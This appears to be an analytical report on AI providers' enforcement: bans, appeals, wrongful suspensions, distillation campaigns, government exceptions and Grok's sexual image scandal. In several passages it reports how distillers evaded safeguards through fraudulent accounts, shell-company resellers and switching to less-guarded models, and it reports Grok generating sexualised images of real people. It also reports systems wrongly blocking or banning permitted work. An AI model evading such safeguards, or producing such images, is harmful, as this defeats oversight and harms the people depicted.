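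All these attributions come from the accusers. Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, but it didn't publish the underlying records. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the July campaign but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recorded no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, but plenty of scepticism from commentators who pointed to Anthropic's own record of taking other people's data. Anthropic's September report doesn't include a response from Alibaba or the other companies it accused either.

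If distillation itself is the offence, a consistent provider would have to act against American competitors and academics as well as the Chinese campaigns. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry-standard technique and its use on closed models a long-standing grey area. Its author helped build the research institute Ai2's Olmo models, which are partly distilled from closed models. The article also says that Elon Musk's xAI distilled from OpenAI. The Chinese campaigns differ because they relied on fraudulent accounts and broke regional rules, which is a good reason to treat them more harshly.

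### Users in unsupported countries

Regional restrictions are hard to enforce against people who hide where they are. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that the company had banned for covert political campaigns. Both had probably reached ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer it. OpenAI thought the first group worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. It couldn't establish which institution was behind the second, so it could ban that group's accounts but didn't know whom to keep out afterward.

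The report describes these groups for what they wrote rather than for their location. An ordinary user in Shanghai breaks the same regional restriction but gives investigators much less reason to look into them. Anthropic's experience suggests such users are common. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

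Anthropic has also used its regional rule against people whose work worried it for other reasons. In May 2026 it banned accounts belonging to researchers who were redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Its biology classifier had let most of the work through because it was designed to target known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the researchers for breaking the regional rule, which a scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken. This difference in treatment is legitimate if Anthropic enforces the rule against everyone it finds breaking it. If Anthropic enforces the rule only when it dislikes the research, it is using the rule to punish conduct that its policy allows.

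Anthropic restricts access by ownership as well as location. It refuses commercial access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so an office in Singapore may be barred because of who owns it, which a check on its network address can't reveal.

### What providers tried in 2026

**Identity checks** link an account to a person more reliably than a payment card or device does. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. In February it had already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most. Because it checks only suspicious accounts, most people don't have to hand over a passport. But people who refuse for privacy reasons also lose access, so a ban for failing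 to verify isn't proof of fraud. The checks also work better for individuals than for organisations, because a document shows who opened the account but not who that person works for.

A developer can impose **limits per device or card** without evidence of misuse. OpenAI's limits, which 机器之心 dates to around November 2, cover its Go, Plus and Pro plans. They make every extra account more expensive, which should discourage small resellers, but they also affect a parent who pays for the whole family. They would do little about the networks that Anthropic described in February, which spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms.

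OpenAI has blocked new accounts more directly in at least one case. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August that the company had banned accounts tied to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and had also blocked new registrations. A registration block can stop scammers before they send more messages, but it has to be narrow enough not to shut out other people nearby.

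OpenAI has required **approval of resellers** since November 20, which simplifies enforcement because the company can now ban an unapproved reseller without proving what its customers did. Two weeks is too short to judge the effect. It will depend largely on how well OpenAI checks who owns the applicants, since Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Approval also can't control what a reseller does with conversations it has already recorded. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require a Claude account.

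**Sharing signals** helps companies see beyond their own traffic. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and partners who had seen the same actors helped confirm some of its February attributions. OpenAI also passes on leads, and it recommends that companies align their enforcement criteria with their partners'. But sharing can also spread mistakes. If provider A wrongly links a freelancer to a fraud network and provider B acts on the tip, the freelancer loses both accounts, and a successful appeal to A may not restore the account with B. The second company should therefore investigate before acting on a shared signal, and any correction should reach everyone who received the original.

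The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) against discouraging legitimate use, including authorised distillation. This matters when companies share information about banned users, because one company may permit behaviour that another forbids.

Providers can also make stolen answers less useful, no matter which account requests them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers succeeded in extracting the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54% of the time on average from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra.

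These results are more encouraging than anything the companies have published about bans. But if a 90% cut applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, about 15 million exchanges would remain, almost as many as all three companies made in the February case. Honest developers are also affected. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests but charges for requests it stops, and that some developers had to redesign their software. OpenAI's paper gave no such error rate.

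### Does a ban stop misuse or move it?

Counting bans can overstate how much harm they prevent, because some banned users return and others go elsewhere. Suppose a provider bans 100 equally active scammers. Fifty return undetected, 30 switch to another model that lets them do 60% as much, and 20 stop. The bans prevent all the scams of the 20 who stop and 40% of those of the 30 who switch, so they remove 32% of the harm.

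The best-documented case of users switching models in Anthropic's September report followed stronger safeguards, not a ban. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because Anthropic's cyber safeguards got in the way. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6, an older Claude model, and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

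Many operators don't need to switch models after a ban because they already use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Closing its ChatGPT accounts would remove one of its several tools.

Downloadable models are the most obvious alternative for banned users. Yet the two groups that OpenAI banned in June had gone to the trouble of using ChatGPT even though Chinese models were available to them. OpenAI couldn't determine why, and noted that a related Chinese strategy favours downloadable models run locally. The groups presumably found ChatGPT better or more convenient, in which case losing it was a setback. ChatGPT's advantage shrinks as downloadable models improve, and distillation helps them improve. Anthropic's ban on distillers therefore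 also helps keep its other bans effective, because a scammer with a good enough copy of Claude wouldn't need an account that Anthropic could ban.

Governments can act against an organisation in ways that a provider can't. OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract capabilities from American models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but not enough. Sanctions would be harder to escape than a ban, but they would need much better evidence than the companies have made public so far.

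A provider can count the banned users it recognises when they return, but it can't tell on its own whether the rest stopped or went to a competitor. Companies that already share signals could take a sample of banned users and count how many turn up at another company within, say, three months. They would still miss anyone who moved to a downloadable model.

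## Wrongful bans and appeals

Providers sometimes ban users who have broken no rule. An appeal is the only allowed way for these users to regain access, since opening a second account would be ban evasion. OpenAI added an appeal mechanism to its terms in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release (Bai 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*). Anthropic and Google also accept appeals, but none of the three companies promises much about how it will handle them.

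### How an appeal works

OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may notify" users of its reasons for a decision and "may reassess" the decision if they appeal. It commits only to reversing a ban if the appeal succeeds. Users appeal through a link in the ban email or, if they can't open the email, through an online form. OpenAI asks for their user and organisation IDs and any relevant context. The IDs are hard to provide for someone who never got an email and can no longer log in to look them up. OpenAI promises a response "as promptly as possible". In *The UK Online Safety Act*, written for British users, it sets a firmer target of 10 business days, though complex cases may take longer.

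To appeal a ban, Anthropic users log in to the closed account and fill in a form. Anthropic's Safeguards team then looks into the ban. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and the volume of email. The Santa Clara Principles call for appeals to be heard by someone who took no part in the ban, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises this in its instructions to users. Users can also contest a warning, through the same link or form as for bans at OpenAI and by email at Anthropic.

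Google differs because a Google account also holds a person's email and photos. When people misuse Gemini or Antigravity, its coding app, Google says it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. People who lose the whole account can appeal through a form, and Google is extending text-message verification so that more of them can recover their accounts themselves.

A ban also affects stored work and money. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export or delete their data, though it may restrict the export depending on what they did. OpenAI's export tool requires users to be logged in, so a banned user can lose their whole chat history. OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?* describes payments as "generally non-refundable" and makes refunds subject to compliance with its terms, which is what a banned user and OpenAI disagree about. Anthropic has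 refunded at least one banned user, according to the blogger hugodaniel, who wrote in *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* that he heard nothing about his appeal and then received a credit note.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of mistakes

Wrongful bans leave little public evidence. The provider has the conversations and its reasons for the ban, and the user knows what they were trying to do, but outsiders usually have none of this information. The main exception is a successful appeal, because the provider then agrees that it made a mistake.

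Appeals are an unreliable measure of wrongful bans because many wrongly banned users never appeal, and some users who broke the rules do. The provider also reviews its own decision, so a rejected appeal may mean that the ban was right or that nobody reviewed it properly.

In the earlier example, a provider bans 81,000 violators and 24,975 innocent people, so almost 24% of its bans are wrong. Suppose 30% of the innocent people and 5% of the violators appeal, which makes about 11,500 appeals. If reviewers reinstate 60% of the innocent people who appeal and no violators, they overturn about 4,500 bans, which is 39% of appeals but only 4% of all bans. If the reviewers become careless and reinstate only 20% of the innocent people who appeal, the provider overturns 1.4% of its bans and appears more accurate, even though it wrongly banned the same number of people.

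Social networks reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed, according to the European Commission. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

Complaints on forums are weaker evidence still. A reseller and an innocent customer can write the same post, and a reader can't check either.

### Documented cases

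OpenAI made the clearest admission on June 5, 2026, when it reported on its status page that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the updates, shows that OpenAI marked the incident as resolved within three hours, found more affected users that evening, and closed the incident almost 17 hours after it began. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had wrongly suspended or what the issue was.

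A user in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported receiving a ban email on June 5 and an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but couldn't say how long that would take. We don't know whether this was one of the mistaken suspensions. If it was, the appeal system upheld the same kind of ban that OpenAI was reversing in other cases. Another user said in a separate post, also titled *Account Deactivated*, that OpenAI had admitted the error and promised to restore the account but never did.

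The reverse-engineering bans of October 2026 are more informative because they depended on what a rule meant. Reverse engineering means taking a device or program apart to learn how it works. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) described people who used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to revive abandoned gadgets or remove surveillance ads from their televisions, and who then ran into refusals, warnings or bans. One of them, a security researcher known on X as log4j, had been working on a Samsung television. OpenAI banned the researcher's account on October 23 for "Cyber Abuse", and the researcher lost about $500 of credit.

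Three days later Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI restored the account eight days after that, on November 3, and apologised in an email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The evidence for the email is the researcher's own screenshot, but Gogineni's post independently supports the idea that OpenAI was banning people for something it allowed.

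VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* traced the first such complaint to October 12. It also found a developer who reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning on November 2 for reviewing the security of their own code, a week after Gogineni promised a fix. Claude users complained of refusals but not of bans. The same request could therefore lead to a refusal from Anthropic but the loss of an account at OpenAI, although OpenAI was the company that said it had no objection.

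On November 28, a developer named Noah posted that Google had banned his account while he was completing an identity check for Antigravity. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reported Google's reply that the suspension was "a mistake on our part" by software that looks for hijacked accounts. The suspension was unrelated to what anyone had asked a model, though many developers had assumed that using Gemini had put his whole Google account at risk. The case shows how easily a security error can be mistaken for enforcement of an acceptable use policy, and anyone who counts wrongful bans from users' posts will mix the two.

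The best-reported case of a whole organisation losing access is Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 of its Claude accounts at once, and staff lost their chat histories and connections to other software. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, wrote that the company didn't have the "faintest idea" which policy it had broken, NDTV reported. Anthropic's email gave no details and offered a Google Form for appeals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Belo regained access after 15 hours and that the suspension had apparently been a false positive, but quoted no statement from Anthropic. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also treats the suspension as a false positive, but its summary is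 AI-generated, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

A similar story is known only from an employee's account. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme wrote that about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to suspension emails. Each email invited the recipient to appeal personally, so the employee at first looked for something they had done wrong. A Reddit version quoted by Raw Signal put the number at about 110 and added that the administrators couldn't see the company's billing because Anthropic had banned them too. Anthropic now has a "Request a review" button for people whose own account is in good standing but whose organisation is on hold, which would help an administrator who can still log in.

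The November wave of OpenAI bans is the least certain case. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't published the total number of bans. On the developer forum, OpenAI's support account only directed people to the appeal form. One person who complained said they belonged to OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity specialists and protected their login with a physical key. They suspected that connecting through servers in different countries had caused the ban.

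Another subscriber said OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed earlier, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). The subscriber denied ever having a second account and said OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. A third user, quoted in VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), said OpenAI rejected a first appeal within minutes and a second, detailed one in about a minute. "That's too fast ..." the user wrote. If the user's timing is right, the speed suggests that no person considered the appeal, though a language model could have read it.

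All of this is the users' word, and OpenAI has not confirmed that any of the November bans was a mistake.

### Do well-known users get their accounts back faster?

Fame seems to give users a second way to reach the provider. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the popular AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. He posted the notice on X, where an Anthropic engineer offered help in the comments. dev.ua, citing TechCrunch, reported that he had his account back a few hours after the post went viral. In Noah's case, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind told a worried developer "we will fix, you have my word", and Google restored the account within a day. Sharma pointed out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

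So employees notice viral complaints and step in. It is harder to tell whether the complaints change how long an appeal takes or who wins it. Belo got its access back in 15 hours after a public outcry, but log4j waited 11 days despite plenty of attention. In June, OpenAI restored a batch of users within a day, regardless of how well known they were.

Publicly reported cases are also a skewed sample. A post by someone whom a provider has plainly wronged spreads further than one by someone with a dubious story, so viral cases would end in quick reversals more often than others even if the provider never looked at social media. And people who get their accounts back after two days have little reason to write about it.

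A provider could settle the question from its own records by comparing appeals that its employees escalated after a public post with similar appeals that nobody escalated. Outsiders could run an experiment. Suppose a consumer group collects 100 people with good evidence of a mistaken ban and publicises 50 of them, chosen at random. If the provider restores 35 of those 50 within a week but only 15 of the others, publicity is the likely reason, because random selection makes the two groups about equally deserving. (The group should then publicise the rest.)

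### How much should a ban notice explain?

The best reason to keep a ban notice brief is that details help abusers avoid the next ban. If a provider tells a distillation network that its accounts shared a payment card, the network will use separate cards for its next accounts. The other reason is volume, since providers won't write an individual explanation for every account in a group ban. Pointless appeals also take up time, and OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process.

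Critics reply that people can't answer an accusation they haven't heard. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, complained that Google could ban him with "No warning. No due process." An API customer in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* said that OpenAI never named a specific violation. Such a customer can put little in an appeal beyond a general claim of innocence.

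A provider can avoid much of this conflict by telling users what they were banned for without revealing how it found out. The only useful words in OpenAI's notice to log4j were "Cyber Abuse", but they were enough for the researcher to guess the cause and explain the work on the television. Belo's notice had nothing comparable. Naming the rule, the kind of activity and the approximate date would have helped Belo without revealing any classifier's threshold.

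Appeals are harder to handle when a ban is based on a link between accounts. A person accused of owning someone else's account needs to know what the link was, but an abuser wants the same information. The provider can reasonably withhold the details from the user, as long as a second reviewer examines them and looks for an innocent explanation.

The number of appeals is a weaker objection to reviewing them than it seems. At 15 minutes each, the 11,500 appeals in the example above would take about 2,900 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work, for a service with 100 million accounts. The greater risk is that a banned network uses a language model to write 5,000 polite appeals in an afternoon, but a provider that banned those accounts as a group can also review them as a group.

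### What a fair appeal needs

The user should get a notice that names the rule and describes the conduct, and should be able to appeal without an ID that only a logged-in user can find. Someone who took no part in the ban should read the user's explanation alongside the conversations. Software could safely approve obvious cases, since a wrongly restored account can be banned again, but a person should confirm every rejection. Appeals should also have a deadline. OpenAI's 10 business days would be reasonable for most people if it were a commitment to everyone, but it is very long for a company whose entire staff has lost access.

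While an appeal is open, developers should let users download their work, apart from material that is illegal or dangerous in itself. Anthropic's rules already come close to this. Developers should also refund unused credit even if the ban stands, unless the payment was fraudulent.

A provider that reverses a wrongful ban should restore the whole account. VPNLab.io reported that after an earlier round of complaints in late June, one subscriber said OpenAI had apologised and returned the account but reset it to the free plan. The provider also has to correct its own records and any it shared with other companies.

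Outside review would help in disputed cases, but only if the reviewer can see the evidence. The Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and online platforms in the EU. In the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), social media platforms were "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needed. An AI provider would have to hand over private chats, which it could do with the user's consent.

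After a successful appeal, the most important step for consistency is for the provider to find and reverse similar bans. A classifier that banned one person for permitted work has probably banned others for the same thing, and some of them will not have appealed or posted about it. By November 10, OpenAI had not said how many accounts its mistake over reverse engineering had affected, or whether their owners would get them back.

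## Whether the same rules apply to every customer

Providers also treat customers differently on purpose, by publishing exceptions, negotiating private terms with particular customers, and leaving some rules unenforced. Any of these can be fair if the provider has made its reason public and would accept it from anyone else in the same position. Otherwise the provider may just be favouring one customer.

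### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company write looser terms for "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract and its safeguards limit the harm enough. A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* listed what the company considers: whether its models suit the task, what the agency may legally do, whether the agency will keep talking to Anthropic, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. Most of these criteria could apply to any government, but Anthropic alone decides who meets them.

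The page gave one example of a permitted use, foreign intelligence analysis, and listed uses that stayed forbidden, including weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations". The US Defense Department had looser terms, which by January 2026 also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic may think an authorised military hack isn't malicious, but another country's defence ministry would have concluded from the page that hacking was forbidden, and might never have asked for permission.

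The remaining limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see or block the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the government version of the model, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The department had unusually wide permissions, and Anthropic could barely check how it used them. Ordinary customers' traffic, by contrast, passes through classifiers that can stop an answer.

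### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

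Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it didn't think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that applies to any army. It also called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights. This second objection is harder to apply evenly, because Anthropic's general policy forbids tracking people of any nationality without their consent, while this part of the department's terms protected only Americans. US law also protects Americans more than foreigners abroad, which may explain the difference, but it isn't obvious why a fundamental right should depend on nationality.

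Anthropic refused to waive two rules for the department, even though their agreement was worth up to $200 million and Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company that would waive any rule for a big enough customer would have agreed. But Anthropic had been willing to waive most of its other rules, and outsiders learned this only because the dispute ended up in court.

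Anthropic may have been willing to make exceptions to the last two red lines as well. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that the department could call in real time to ask for an exception. If he's right, the decision would have depended on who at Anthropic took the call. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

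In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and she struck down the designation. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

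On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. If the September ruling stands, a provider that won't loosen its rules for the US military risks losing all military work, so the next provider asked to do so will have more reason to agree.

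### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of the blacklisting. The table compares the agreement's main terms with those Anthropic had before the dispute. OpenAI's terms come from *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), as amended on March 2.

| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one | "All lawful purposes" |
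| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed | No use by the department's own agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement |
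| Checks on use | Anthropic can't see prompts or intervene | OpenAI runs classifiers, and staff with security clearance work alongside the department |

OpenAI accepted weaker wording on weapons but kept stronger checks. It says its red line prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract bans this only where another rule requires human control, so it might allow more if the department relaxed its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies, though only one directive in the published text is dated.

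OpenAI relies more on its control of the system. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on devices that could be built into a weapon, and it says it can "independently verify" that the department respects the red lines. Anthropic could not do this. But a classifier can't track what an officer does with an answer, and because the work is classified, outsiders can't check what OpenAI finds. If OpenAI did find a breach, it could end the contract, but that would be a hard decision after what had just happened to Anthropic.

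OpenAI asked the government to make the same terms available to all AI companies. It didn't say whether it would offer those terms to an allied government, so it's unclear whether it made the exception under a general standard or because this customer is important.

### Vetted access for security and biology work

Some professionals need answers that a model's classifiers normally block. Providers let them apply for looser safeguards and check who they are before granting access. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for cybersecurity specialists. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. The software blocks less of members' work, but they still have to follow the full usage policy, so a member who breaks into a stranger's network violates the same rule as anyone else.

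Under its published criteria, Anthropic may refuse an organisation if defence is not its main business, if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity, or if it operates where a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest tier.

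These grounds are relevant to the risk and apply to everyone, but they leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. A small security company in Turkey with police clients could be rejected for its location or its customers, and it couldn't tell from the published criteria which had mattered. The programme's page doesn't describe a way to appeal.

The caution about military customers is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's contract, which allowed offensive hacking. The department used Claude through partner platforms, where Anthropic couldn't see what it did. This weakens the argument Anthropic could make that it knows a government department better than it knows a small supplier's customers.

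Access also depends on matters that have little to do with whether the work is legitimate:

- The programme isn't open to people on the free plan, as Anthropic states in its October update. A volunteer who maintains open-source software has to pay for Claude before applying.
- Individuals can get only Defense Access. Red-team work means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and a freelancer who does it for a living can't apply for the tier of that name.
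- An approved company can use the model on its own code, but it needs separate approval to do security work for clients. Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications from companies that want to build the model into a product.
- On Amazon Bedrock, only customers with an exemption from data retention can join, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires. A customer willing to have its data stored and reviewed is therefore shut out, while one with an exemption gets in.

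Anthropic has a reason for most of these limits. Organisations are easier to verify than freelancers, for instance, and people Anthropic has never checked can get the capability through a product. Excluding the free plan is harder to justify, since the programme verifies identity anyway.

Developers may also make private exceptions to their published rules. In an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic told organisations with zero-data-retention agreements that they weren't eligible and should contact their sales representative. The form didn't specify what a representative could arrange, but customers without one had nobody to ask. In an older description of the programme, Anthropic listed some uses that it would not unblock through a "self-serve application", which left open whether a large customer could negotiate.

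Biology has similar arrangements. Anthropic's usage policy mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might get exemptions. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

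A university laboratory should get the same access as any other applicant doing the same research with the same precautions. To check this, outsiders would need the number of applications, the reasons for refusals and the waiting times for each type of applicant. Anthropic aims to answer security applications within seven business days, but this target doesn't show which applicants wait longer.

### Grok's sexual images of real people

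The clearest example of an unenforced rule comes from xAI, now SpaceXSI. Its chatbot, Grok, answers users publicly on X, the social network the company also owns. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture posted there, and users began asking Grok to put women they didn't know into bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results as replies, even though xAI's policy at the start of 2026 already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

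The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X in 11 days from December 29. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. The New York Times put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more in nine days.

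Neither total is a count of violations. The campaign group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and a picture of someone in a bikini isn't pornographic in the usual sense. Some of the pictures may have shown consenting adults or people who don't exist. So xAI could argue that many of the 3 million images complied with its policy as written, though it couldn't argue this about the sexualised images of children.

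Grok's own account posted the images publicly, so difficulty detecting them doesn't explain the delay. On January 9, X limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It later argued that paying users were easier to hold accountable, but being able to trace people who digitally undress strangers doesn't justify letting them continue. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that X would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

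The January changes left gaps. Reuters journalists made 55 requests to the Grok chatbot in the days around the announcement, and 45 of them produced sexualised pictures, even though the journalists had told it that the people in the photos didn't consent.

There is less information about what happened to the users. Elon Musk had warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Indian media, citing government sources, reported in January that X had deleted more than 600 accounts after a government complaint. That is a small number compared with the estimates, even though one account can produce thousands of pictures.

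Regulators focused on the company. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, opened an investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing non-consensual sexual images. These actions put more pressure on the company than its own policy had, though none was a finding that it had broken the law.

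Changing the model was the right response, since blocking an edit protects the victim in a way that a later ban doesn't. But the company had the rule before the scandal and could have tested the editing feature against it before release. SpaceXSI's current policy explicitly mentions undressing real people, which covers much more of what users were asking Grok to do.

### Llama's licence

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama forbids using the model for military purposes, warfare or espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a chatbot for military use on an older Llama model. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had no account to close and couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded. Three days after the report, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their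 contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the permission to several US allies.

Meta announced this exception publicly, which Anthropic did not do for offensive cyber operations. But the exception depends on which government the customer serves rather than on what the customer does with the model. Meta can defend that as support for the United States and its allies, but it can't say that the same rule applies to everyone.

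Under the licence, Meta can terminate the agreement of anyone who breaks the terms, and that user must then delete the model. An anonymous scammer who has ignored the policy will probably ignore that requirement too. A company with a legal department is more likely to comply, so in practice the licence restrains the users who are easiest to find.

Meta can enforce some terms of its Llama 4 licence much more easily than others. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission. Only a handful of companies are that large, and Meta would notice if one of them launched a product based on Llama. The licence also doesn't give people who live in the EU the right to use the Llama 4 models that handle images, although they may use other companies' products built on them. A student in Lyon who downloads one of these models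 for a class project breaks the terms, but Meta has almost no chance of finding out.

A licence is much better at stopping companies than individuals, so it would be unfair to conclude from this that Meta cares only about large competitors. But Meta knew about this limitation when it chose to release the weights, and it gave up the ability to enforce most of its policy in exchange for wider use of its models.

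### Do providers act faster to protect their own business?

Critics suspect that providers enforce their rules faster when misuse costs them money, as copying and resale do, than when it hurts someone else. Some public evidence supports this. OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts to stop distillation. Anthropic at first secretly downgraded Fable 5's answers on advanced AI development, partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing systems. Both companies have also redesigned their products to make copied answers less useful. By contrast, xAI took about three weeks to restrict an image feature that was drawing attention to its product, and OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account.

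There is also good evidence against the claim. Anthropic did not quickly stop the copying linked to Alibaba, which went on from May to July. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which protected the public but made the model less useful to paying customers. Refusing the Defense Department's terms cost it far more. OpenAI's many child-safety reports are weaker evidence, since the law largely requires them.

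A developer's commercial motives are also hard to separate from its concern for the public. A terrorist attack planned with ChatGPT would be terrible for OpenAI's business, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in preventing one. Copying a model can hurt the public as well as the developer, if the copy lacks the original's safeguards.

Even a large difference in how quickly a provider bans accounts for different offences might have an innocent explanation. Distillers send many requests, so they are easier to notice than a fraudster who needs only a few good letters. Suppose a provider takes 4 days to ban a high-volume account and 20 days to ban a low-volume one, whatever the offence. It bans 1,000 accounts for distillation, 900 of them high-volume, and 1,000 for fraud, 100 of them high-volume. The average ban would then take 5.6 days for distillation and 18.4 days for fraud.

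| Offence | High-volume accounts | Low-volume accounts | Average time to ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 900 | 100 | 5.6 days |
| Fraud | 100 | 900 | 18.4 days |

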